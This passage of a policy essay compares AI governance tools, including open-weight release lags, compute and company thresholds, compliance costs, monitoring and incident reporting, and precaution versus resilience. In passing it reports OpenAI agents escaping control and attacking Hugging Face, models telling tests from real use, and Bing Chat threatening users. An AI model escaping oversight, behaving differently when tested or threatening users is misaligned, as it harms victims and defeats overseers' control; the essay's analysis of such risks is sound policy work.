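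The gap may be larger than four months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks underestimate it by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months. However, some private tests run open models through outside providers, whose versions may perform worse than the original, and this would exaggerate the gap. CAISI, the American testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but was still far behind the leaders. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

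An average lag is also a poor guide to when a particular capability will become public. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. GLM-5.3, released in August, matched closed models from about January or February, before those jumps. Anyone who expected an open equivalent of Mythos Preview four months after April would probably have been too early.

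An open-weight developer can use the lag to learn from other companies' experience with closed models. But if a closed model with similar skills has been in use for six months without serious harm, that is only weak evidence that an open release would be safe. The closed model had safeguards, and its developer could ban abusers, whereas people can alter an open model and run it unobserved.

### Adaptation buffers

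Defenders can also use the lag. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls such a period an adaptation buffer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* explains that it starts when someone first demonstrates a capability, typically at high cost, and gives society time to adapt before the capability is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that using this time well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep the technology out of the wrong hands indefinitely.

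The buffer helps only if defenders hear about the capability and can act before the buffer ends. Suppose a hospital needs one month to get access to a closed model, two months to find its own weaknesses and three months to fix them. It would finish in time if the lag were seven months, but not if it were four. An uncertainty of three months would therefore matter a great deal to someone planning the hospital's defences.

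Institutions can make better use of the buffer by working faster. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls the capacity to adapt "resilience" and treats adaptation as a necessary complement to restrictions on models. By late May, maintainers had patched only a small share of the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found in open-source software, so more staff for those projects could help as much as a longer delay. Such preparation requires less foresight than setting a capability threshold, because installing security updates faster helps against many kinds of attack. It still costs money, and some threats may have no adequate defence.

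The buffer may also end in stages, as capable models start to run on ordinary hardware and attacks cost less. Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for running GLM-5.3, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model was less successful. A government that counts only the months until the first open release may miss these later changes, each of which could bring in a new group of attackers.

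### What a delay can lose

Restraint can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD cites investment in equipment that has only one use, such as a fishing fleet. If a government banned open release for several years, research groups might dissolve and companies might build their products around closed models. Lifting the ban would not immediately bring the researchers back. Suppose a delay permanently reduces the benefit of a harmless open model from 10 to 7. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 7 = 5.6, slightly less than the 6 from releasing at once.

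Open weights can have considerable benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' files to anyone, and a company can adapt one to its work. Neither has to worry that the developer will change or retire the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Outside researchers can check claims about the model that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

Open models can also help defenders directly. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both may be right about different victims, since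 Hugging Face has many engineers who can deploy a new model during an attack.

One developer's caution may not keep a capability from the public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models with advanced cyber skills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in such warnings because it sells closed models that compete with open ones, and it had no say in Z.ai's decision. An American law against open release would not have bound Z.ai in China either, and the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly doesn't cover open models so far.

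To add such a competitor to the example, suppose it has a probability r of publishing an equivalent model in the second period, with the same effects. Serving first is then worth 15 − 12r, because the competitor's release causes the loss that the developer tried to avoid. This is still better than releasing at once unless r is above 75%. Waiting without serving the model is worth 8 − 12r, which is worse than releasing at once if r is above about 17%.

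If the competitor is certain to publish, serving first is worth 3, compared with 6 for an immediate release. This assumes that nobody uses the delay to prepare. If defenders with early access can cut the loss from 60 to 30, serving first is worth 7 + 8 − 6 = 9, even though the dangerous capability still becomes public.

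## What each kind of tool costs when it is wrong

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights risks making one of two mistakes. A threshold set by legislators applies to many models, so it may both cover some that it shouldn't and miss others that it should.

### The cost of a trigger

Let c be the burden that the rules place on one harmless system, and let L be the loss from one dangerous system that escapes them. Then

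cost of a trigger = harmless systems caught × c + dangerous systems missed × L.

The first term is the cost of over-inclusion and the second is the cost of under-inclusion. The formula leaves out what developers of dangerous systems spend on compliance, because that money buys the protection the law is meant to provide.

Suppose developers release 40 models in a year, and four of them are dangerous. A low compute threshold catches all four, along with 26 harmless models. A high threshold catches two dangerous models and six harmless ones.

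| Threshold | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Cost | Cost after efficiency gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 26 | 0 | 26c | 26c + 2L |
| High | 6 | 2 | 6c + 2L | 6c + 4L |

The low threshold catches 20 more harmless models and two more dangerous ones than the higher threshold, so it is better if missing a dangerous model does more than ten times as much harm as burdening a harmless one. Legislators can judge this without exact figures for either harm.

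The last column shows what happens when developers learn to train with less compute and two more dangerous models fall below each threshold. Both costs rise by 2L, so the low threshold is still better when L exceeds 10c. But neither threshold catches these two models, and if L is 20c, the cost of the better threshold rises from 26c to 66c. A still lower threshold could catch them, but it would also catch many small harmless models. If it added 300 of these, it would be worth adopting only if L exceeded 150c.

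The formula also assumes that the rules prevent the whole loss whenever they apply. If they prevent half of it, the low threshold is better only when L exceeds 20c.

A low threshold also spreads evaluators more thinly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that this draws attention away from the most serious risks. If evaluators therefore missed one dangerous model, the low threshold would cost 26c + L, and L would again have to exceed 20c.

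### What compliance costs

Most estimates of c come from people with a stake in the debate. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter duties for general-purpose models, published its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The analysis estimates the costs of complying with a demanding draft of the rules for a model trained with 10^25 operations. It assumes five additional employees would spend four months on internal tests, at a cost of about €480,000. Outside evaluation would add €138,000, and documentation and quality management €360,000.

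Compliance would cost about €980,000 in total, or 0.42% of the €234 million that The Future Society estimates a developer would invest in such a model. The percentage is low partly because the investment includes buying the chips. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts training costs at tens of millions of euros. If training cost €50 million, compliance would add about 2%.

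Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute has collected official US estimates of compliance costs and made some of his own. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) discusses a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. The department expected compliance to take 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Rinehart asked language models how long a developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their estimates are for the bill before lawmakers amended it, when it still required audits.

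| Rules | Who made the estimate | Estimated burden |
|---|---|---|
| Draft EU duties for a model at 10^25 FLOP | The Future Society | About €980,000 per model |
| Proposed US reporting rule | Commerce Department | 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies |
| The same rule | The head of a cryptocurrency company | $570,000–815,500 a year per company |
| RAISE Act before its amendment | Language models, at Rinehart's request | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year, then 280–1,600 a year |

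At $150 an hour, the Commerce Department's estimate comes to about $50,000 a year, and the highest estimate for the RAISE Act comes to about $420,000. Three industry associations said the department's estimate was much too low. It also depends on how many companies share the 5,000 hours. With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours. Official paperwork estimates have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 Government Accountability Office review that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Using a language model avoids an official's bias, but its estimates aren't based on experience running a compliance department either.

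Other estimates for the EU are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) puts the cost at up to €400,000, or 17% of development costs, for some systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 study, published before the Act had a chapter on general-purpose models. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but this was for a high-risk system such as a safety component. These figures are a poor guide to the burden on frontier models, for which the same sum would be a far smaller share of the budget.

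The RAISE Act's sponsors argued that dozens of developers had shown such duties were manageable by signing the EU's code of practice (New York State Senate's *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025)). Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, also judged the heaviest duties in the code's second draft mostly feasible for big companies (*Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). This is good evidence that Microsoft or OpenAI can meet the duties, but weaker evidence that the smaller companies a fixed threshold eventually covers can do so.

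The burden depends even more on what the trigger requires. The estimates mostly cover tests and paperwork, so they leave out the cost of delay. If a licence delayed a harmless model by a month and so lost it $100 million in earnings, c would be at least $100 million, before counting customers' losses. In the example with 40 models, if c is $1 million for a disclosure law, the low threshold is better when L exceeds $10 million. For the licence, L would have to exceed $1 billion. A threshold that suits a disclosure law may therefore be much too low for a licensing law.

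### Why nobody knows the loss

L is an average over everything that might happen when the rules don't cover a dangerous model. It depends on how likely someone is to cause a disaster with the model, how much damage follows, and how much of that damage would have happened without the model. No frontier model is known to have caused a disaster on the scale these laws are meant to prevent, so there is no record to calculate the average from. California's figure of $1 billion in damage is a legal minimum for a catastrophe, not an estimate of a typical one.

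Suppose a dangerous model has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion in damage. L is then $10 million, ten times a burden of $1 million, so the two thresholds cost the same. The low threshold is clearly better if the chance is 2%, and the high one is if it is 0.5%, but nobody can measure such probabilities that finely.

Rare extreme outcomes make the average even less certain. A 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in damage adds $100 million to L, ten times as much as the 1% chance of a smaller disaster. People who disagree about that chance will disagree about the threshold even if they accept the same compliance estimates. Better data may not settle this disagreement quickly, since even the toll of Vioxx, which millions of people took, is known only roughly.

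### Models on the wrong side of the threshold

DeepSeek's V3 is an example of a capable model that falls below the EU's threshold. It activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold and less than a tenth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. V3 still beat the Llama model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. R1, which DeepSeek made from V3's base model, came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and programming. If its reasoning training added a fifth to the total, R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, also below the threshold.

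Accounting choices can make such models look even cheaper. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) notes that DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for V3. That figure left out R1, which had been a teacher for the final version of V3. Counting all of R1's compute towards V3 would still give only about 7 × 10^24 operations, though this omits failed experiments and other work that DeepSeek hasn't disclosed. Stricter accounting might therefore not have brought V3 under the rules, but the Commission could have done so by designating it.

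A training compute threshold of 10^26 operations has the same problem with OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within a few months, although it probably took too little compute to reach that threshold.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. Both probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so the EU's threshold would cover both, but a threshold between the two amounts would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

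These are errors in identifying advanced models, which may not have been dangerous. Society loses L only if a missed model is dangerous.

Examples of over-inclusion are easier to find. Llama 3.1 405B will always be above the EU's current compute threshold, however far it falls behind newer models. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* also warns that strict thresholds could burden large models for climate research or public health. That would be a serious drawback of a law that covered every large model, but the EU and California rules cover only general-purpose models.

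### Other triggers and how to game them

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of models. In their example, a law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They expect the group of leading companies to change more slowly than the models, so legislators would have to update this trigger less often.

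With a company trigger, officials also don't have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The company could instead report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything it is training, storing or using. The rules could cover dangers that no model threshold can detect, such as the theft of an important algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Similarly, American law often regulates banks as institutions because their products change quickly and a failure in one part of the business can make others unsafe.

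Companies might split their spending among several legal entities to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could treat such entities as one company, as banking law does for entities under common control. The more serious weakness is that a developer that spends less than the limit can make a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread to developers well behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Bommasani and colleagues consider company-level triggers generally undesirable.

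New York has adopted part of this idea. Lawmakers agreed to replace a threshold based on the cost of compute with a $500 million revenue threshold (Loring, *New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). The amended law also has a compute threshold of 10^26 operations and exempts companies that only use or build on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Revenue is easy to check, but a laboratory that spent $5 billion of investors' money on training before it sold anything would escape the duties for large developers, even though it would be well above Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending threshold.

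A trigger based on measured capability is closer to the danger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have CAISI develop and maintain a capability-based definition. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law covers it, so a developer that wants to avoid the law has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive especially harmful because the public relies on the companies' own research into the risks. Outside testers would reduce the problem if they could get the model to perform at its best.

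Suppose testing a model costs a quarter of c, and the tests miss one of the four dangerous models and wrongly flag two harmless ones. Testing all 40 models would cost 10c, for a total of 12c + L. This is better than the high compute threshold if L exceeds 6c, and better than the low one if L is below 14c. Testing only the 30 models above the low threshold would reduce the total to 9.5c + L without missing any additional dangerous models. Using compute as a first filter can therefore save money, until efficiency gains move dangerous models below the threshold.

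Legislators could also use reach, such as the number of users. Reach suits harms that grow with the audience, like the flattery of the faulty GPT-4o update. It works poorly for models that few people use, and the internal OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had no customers. Reach is also unknown before release, and a developer could keep its user count low by distributing a model through other companies.

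| Trigger | Harmless systems it may catch | Dangerous systems it may miss | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Older large models | Efficient or distilled models | Leave some of the work out of the count |
| Company spending | Routine products of large companies | Models from cheaper developers | Split the company or reclassify spending |
| Measured capability | Models that do well on a test but not in practice | Models with dangers nobody tested for | Avoid testing or test badly |
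| Reach | Popular but harmless products | Internal or specialised models | Divide users among several products |

Combining criteria helps only if legislators choose carefully between "and" and "or". Suppose a compute trigger catches half of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones, while a company trigger catches 75% and 30%. If their errors are independent, a law that requires both conditions catches 37.5% of the dangerous models and 6% of the harmless ones, while a law that requires either catches 87.5% and 44%. With the same 40 models, the second law is better if L exceeds about 7c. In reality the errors overlap because large companies tend to train large models, so combining the triggers would change these rates less.

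Casper and colleagues prefer separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which would be enough. A developer can save compute by paying people to write training data, or save money by generating the data with a model, but keeping both totals low is harder. Casper and colleagues also want itemised accounts that an auditor can check. Work that only reduces risks to society would be exempt, so that developers don't cut safety tests to stay below a threshold.

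### What it costs to act later

Tools that respond to observed behaviour don't need to sort the models in advance, but they cost money even when they work. Somebody has to watch every model, including the harmless ones. Staffing one monitoring post around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours. At $300,000 each, that is $1.5 million a year. A regulator also has to keep paying its expert staff through quiet years.

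The first victims bear the harm that occurs before anyone responds. OpenAI finished withdrawing its faulty GPT-4o update about five days after releasing it, while Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion after 83 days. A fault that did the same amount of harm every day would do almost 17 times as much in 83 days as in five.

To compare this with a threshold, suppose that monitoring each of the 40 models costs a quarter of c and that withdrawing each of the four dangerous ones costs c. Let s be the share of L that occurs before the response. The total is then

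10c + 4c + 4sL = 14c + 4sL.

If the response prevents 95% of each loss, s is 0.05 and the total is 14c + 0.2L, which is less than the low threshold's 26c as long as L is below 60c. If the harm is complete before anyone can respond, s is 1 and the total is 14c + 4L, which is less than 26c only if L is below 3c. Acting later therefore works well for large but slow harms and poorly for sudden disasters.

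The harm from withdrawing a model can far exceed c if a hospital or a bank depends on it, and officials can withdraw a harmless model by mistake. When the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, customers went without the model for more than two weeks. If Anthropic was right, a tool that acts after release was over-inclusive, and the burden fell on people who had already built their work around the model.

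Compensation can't make up for the worst losses. Money doesn't restore a life, and a company worth $50 billion could pay at most 5% of $1 trillion in damage. Insurance works well when only a few customers suffer a loss each year, but a single AI disaster could harm many customers at once and bankrupt the insurer. Governments could require developers to contribute to a common fund in advance, but they would have to estimate L to set its size.

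### Who pays

The tools also differ in who bears these costs:

| Tool | Who pays to run it | Who pays if it is too strict | Who pays if it is too lax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or approval | Developers and taxpayers | Developers, and customers who have to wait | Victims |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Developers and taxpayers | Developers, who write unnecessary reports | Victims whom a warning could have helped |
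| Staged release | The developer, through delayed sales | Users and defenders without access | Early users and people their actions affect |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | Developers and their customers | Users who depend on the model | The first victims |
| Liability | Developers, insurers and courts | Developers facing weak claims | Victims, or taxpayers who help them |

Legislators can shift some of these costs to developers. Illinois will make large developers pay assessments that support the regulator, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). From January 2027, a covered developer must have paid its fee and filed a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers may pass such costs on to their customers, but accident victims often have no contract with the developer and no say in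 how much risk it takes.

Predictable growth has so far helped governments place most of the regulatory burden on a few large developers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track the companies with the most compute and roughly predict what their next models would do. If dangerous capabilities increasingly come from cheap models or from how people use them, legislators may want to regulate many more businesses.

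That could be expensive even if each business had little to do. Rinehart describes an official study of California's privacy rules, which estimated that a risk assessment would take a business 120 hours in the first year. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to do one, they would spend about 6.3 million hours and $354 million. The Commerce Department's reporting rule for frontier developers would have taken 5,000 hours.

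## How the tools sort by the foresight they need

A governance tool has greater downsides when the forecast behind it is wrong, so it helps to know which tools depend most on forecasts. The simplest division is between tools that act before a system demonstrates its capabilities and tools that act after, but the nine cases only partly support it. The table lists the cases roughly from the longest forecast needed to the shortest.

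| Tool | When it acts | What someone has to predict, and how far ahead | What a surprise does | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing weights | Once, at release | What anyone will ever do with the model | Nobody can withdraw the model | GLM-5.3 and Firefox |
| Product approval with surveillance | Before sale and afterwards | Whether test results hold for years of wider use | Harm appears after sale, but the product can still be withdrawn | Vioxx, Boeing 737 MAX |
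| Compute threshold | Around the start of training | How compute relates to capability, for several years | The rule covers outdated models and misses efficient ones | The EU's 10^25 FLOP |
| If-then commitment | When a test or forecast triggers it | Which capabilities will be dangerous, and how long safeguards take, up to two years ahead | Safeguards come late, or the company changes its promise | Anthropic's safety buffer |
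| Approval of AI models | Before training or release | What a planned model will do, or which tests a finished one will need, months ahead | A dangerous model passes or a harmless one waits | US licensing proposals and voluntary testing |
| Disclosure | By release, then regularly | Which developers and risks matter, until the next revision of the law | Officials may get no warning, and can't stop the model | California's SB 53 |
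| Staged release | Between stages | Whether early users will reveal the problems before competitors catch up, weeks to a year ahead | The developer can stop at a small group | GPT-2, Project Glasswing |
| Incident reporting | After an incident | Which events should count, until the next revision of the definition | Reports still work if the first harm is bearable | OpenAI's agent intrusions |
| Monitoring and withdrawal | During use | Which signs to watch for, days or weeks ahead | The developer returns to an earlier version | The GPT-4o rollback |

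When a tool applies doesn't by itself determine how much foresight it needs. California's law makes developers publish information before or at release, yet it still works after most surprises in capability growth. A developer that publishes weights can test the finished model first, but still has to consider everything people may do with it later.

### Foresight is a matter of degree

How much foresight a tool needs depends heavily on how long its forecast has to last, because errors compound. Under the fast and slow estimates of efficiency gains, required compute differs by about 10% after one month, a factor of 1.8 after six months, and a factor of 37 after three years. A regulator that revises its compute threshold twice a year therefore needs much less foresight than one that leaves it unchanged for three years, although both use the same measure and act at the same moment.

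A developer can't undo the publication of weights, but how much foresight it needs still depends on its alternatives. In the two-period example of open release, a developer needed a much less precise estimate of the danger if it could first offer the model from its own servers, because it could learn from that reversible step instead of relying only on a forecast.

### Late tools need different predictions

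Tools that act late depend on people noticing the harm, being able to bear it, and responding faster than it spreads. Relying on these tools therefore also involves predictions, though not about capability growth.

Bommasani and colleagues value incident reporting partly because regulators don't have to list every possible harm beforehand. They also warn that compliance can be low even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works best for risks that regulators and companies both want to address.

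The speed of the harm matters as much as its size. Suppose an attack has 10 victims at first, the number doubles every d days, and society can bear at most B victims. The time available for detection and response together is

d × log₂(B/10).

If the limit is 1,000 victims and the number doubles every week, people have about 46 days to respond. If it doubles every day, they have less than a week. Raising the limit tenfold adds only 3.3 doublings, whereas halving the speed of the spread doubles the time available. OpenAI's five-day withdrawal of the GPT-4o update would be just fast enough even if the number doubled every day. The 88 days between the Medicare intrusion and the closure of the portal would be too long in either case.

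Yet although nobody stopped the Medicare intrusion for almost three months, it did little known damage because the harm didn't grow. A late tool can work despite slow detection if the harm stays small, but Australia could hardly have planned on that, since it didn't know about the intrusion.

### The trigger and the duty are separate choices

Legislators choose a trigger, which determines who a rule covers, and a duty, which determines what those covered must do. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of duty. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is process regulation.

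Casper and colleagues argue that limited scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because these rules can produce the missing information. If developers above a compute threshold only have to register their models, a badly chosen threshold may cause some companies unnecessary paperwork, a risk that Casper and colleagues consider practically negligible. The same threshold could do much more damage if developers above it needed permission to train.

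This argument is convincing for overly broad rules but less so for overly narrow ones. California's reporting duty, for example, did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A broader definition could bury important reports among trivial ones, so Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms and revising it as reports come in. A tight definition can list specific events without setting a minimum level of damage.

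The trigger also limits which duties are possible, because each metric has what Bommasani and colleagues call a "determination time", the moment when people can first measure it. If a law covers models with more than a million users, it can't make developers take precautions with the training data, because training is over before anyone can count the users. A duty that applies early needs a trigger that people can measure by then, even if the trigger is crude.

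### Testers have to know what to look for

Testing a finished model requires no forecast of capability growth, but it does require the right tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study of language models that researchers had retrained to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed similar, so benchmarks alone would not have revealed the change. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

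Even the right test can become outdated without any change to the model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), by Goemans, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind and GovAI, identifies several ways this happens. One of its examples is Qwen3-4B, a small open model that matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini once researchers found a better way to use additional compute when it answers.

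Giving a model software tools can have a similar effect. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep combined a language model with software for reading and debugging code, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown software flaw. A government could also give a model classified data that the developer's testers never had. Earlier research found that specialised data can improve performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pre-training compute.

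Testers therefore need some foresight, though more about users than about future models. Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. It would make sense to give test results an expiry date and test again sooner if a new technique spreads.

### Combining early triggers with later evidence

Governments can use an early, cheap trigger to decide whom to watch, and later evidence to decide whom to restrict. A developer might register a training run when it passes a compute threshold. Officials or independent testers would then examine the finished model, and the results would determine how widely the developer could release it. Monitoring and incident reports could reopen that decision. If one part fails, another may still work:

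| What goes wrong | What can still help | What that requires |
|---|---|---|
| The compute threshold misses an efficient model | An incident report or an expert's alert | Someone recognises the danger |
| The tests miss a capability | A small first stage of release | Early users come across the capability |
| Monitoring would detect the harm too late | Restrictions based on earlier tests | The tests covered that danger |
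| The forecast was too slow, and safeguards aren't ready | A delay or a narrower release | The developer accepts the delay, or someone can enforce it |

The parts help each other less if they miss the same dangers. If nobody has thought of a danger, testers won't test for it and the monitoring software may not flag it. Reports from people outside the company are especially useful then, because a victim can notice harm that doesn't fit any category on the developer's list.

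*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) develops a combination of this kind for models that companies use internally. It is based on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, which requires riskier banks to hold more capital. Riskier AI models would similarly require stricter controls, such as network isolation or independent audits. Measurements from the past few weeks or quarters would set the normal level of control. If a test showed that a model had crossed a threshold set in advance, the controls would tighten at once. The slower measurements make the system harder to game, and the test allows it to respond to a sudden jump.

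One of Mehta's measures multiplies a model's effective training compute by its autonomy and its reach, each rated from 0 to 1. Suppose a company tests a new model in an isolated environment. The model has an effective training compute of 10^27 operations and an autonomy of 0.9, but its isolation limits its reach to 0.01, so it scores 9 × 10^24. An older model with 10^26 operations, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.8 scores 4 × 10^25, more than four times as much.

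The new model's low score would be misleading if the model could escape, as OpenAI's agents did. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for very capable models. With a minimum of 0.1, the new model would score 9 × 10^25 and receive the stricter controls. Regulators would still have to choose that minimum without knowing how likely an escape is.

Mehta also wants a government coordinator to pass reports to independent groups of experts, who would have agreed beforehand on how to respond. Such a system could have helped OpenAI act on the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack. But nobody has tested it, and the two American agencies Mehta has in mind have no power to require such reports.

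### Precaution before evidence

Some researchers want strict rules before there is clear evidence of harm, because the first failure could be too large to recover from. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, argue that being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. They want developers to show that their plans keep risks acceptable, and governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. Tests can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so decisions that assume a system lacks one need large safety margins.

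This position doesn't require predicting when dangerous AI will arrive. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues propose strict requirements that would take effect automatically if AI reached certain capabilities, and would relax if progress slowed. People who expect slow progress could accept this, because it is easier to show that a limited system is safe. Somebody would still have to choose the right capabilities and recognise them in time, which Anthropic found difficult.

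Casper and colleagues add that waiting for evidence gives more weight to harms that are easy to observe. Companies also decide what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.

A clean record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986. By the calculation used for drug trials, nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. Casper and colleagues list 15 policies that would produce better evidence, including model registration, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. They ask for less than Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, because they accept that uncertainty can justify postponing substantive restrictions.

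The strongest measures are justified only if an early failure could be catastrophic and hard to reverse. The incidents of 2026 don't settle whether one could be. OpenAI's agents did things the company hadn't intended, which supports the concern about control, but the victims could repair the damage.

### Resilience and later correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the chance of such a catastrophe. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they point out that an insurer can use records of past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but no comparable record or precise model exists for AI catastrophes. If they are right, the cost formula for a trigger can show what people disagree about, but legislators can't use it to choose a threshold.

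They conclude that rules applied in advance suit AI poorly, because the risks are hard to identify before people use a system. They prefer resilience, which also involves acting early but requires much less foresight. For example, a hospital can keep backups without knowing which model an attacker will use.

In a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that efforts to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands can delay access by at most a few months. Nuclear controls can rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no similar physical bottleneck. To preserve that delay, governments would need increasingly strict controls on open-weight models and on access to closed ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these controls ineffective.

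Kapoor and Narayanan also cite the history of software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan still don't expect a smooth transition to AI, and they think schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They see some value in testing models before release if it gives defenders more time.

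Kapoor and Narayanan's argument for resilience depends on whether defenders can use new capabilities at least as well as attackers, and soon enough. The evidence from Project Glasswing is mixed. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, but volunteers patched few of the flaws reported to them. Resilience also needs money and cooperation from many institutions, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record of providing either.

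The two camps agree on several low-regret measures, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They disagree most about measures that help against one danger and worsen another. Open models can strengthen defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but they could also spread a system that nobody can control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work on such measures. They would cautiously encourage open models for now, while preparing to change that policy if AI develops differently than they expect.

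### Rules that change with the evidence

A third approach is to change the rules as evidence arrives. Xavier wants public bodies to classify each use of AI partly by how easily they can reverse an error. An office could then experiment with a program that sorts letters, but take much more care with one that helps decide who goes to prison. Xavier also proposes reviewing the rules every three or six months, with automatic triggers for urgent cases.

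This approach depends on whether institutions can recognise important changes and act in time. Even a quarterly review could have missed the jump in cyberattack skills between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Open-weight models could catch up between one six-monthly review and the next. Automatic triggers would be faster, but they work only for changes that somebody has anticipated.

The power to adapt a rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it well. The European Commission left its compute threshold unchanged, and Anthropic weakened some of its commitments. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for each review and requiring an explanation if the rules stay the same. They could also require an outside body to approve any change that weakens a safeguard.

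### If growth became predictable

Suppose forecasters could reliably say a year in advance when AI would acquire each dangerous capability. Developers could start building safeguards in time, and AISI would know better which tests to prepare. Approval before training would be easier to defend, since officials would know more about what a planned model could do. The precautionary case for very large safety margins would weaken, and so would Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to rules in advance.

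But a correct forecast would not force anyone to act on it. The growth of training compute was predictable, yet the EU set no schedule for raising its threshold. Competition could still lead a company to release a model before its safeguards were ready, and officials would still have to judge how much harm each capability would do.

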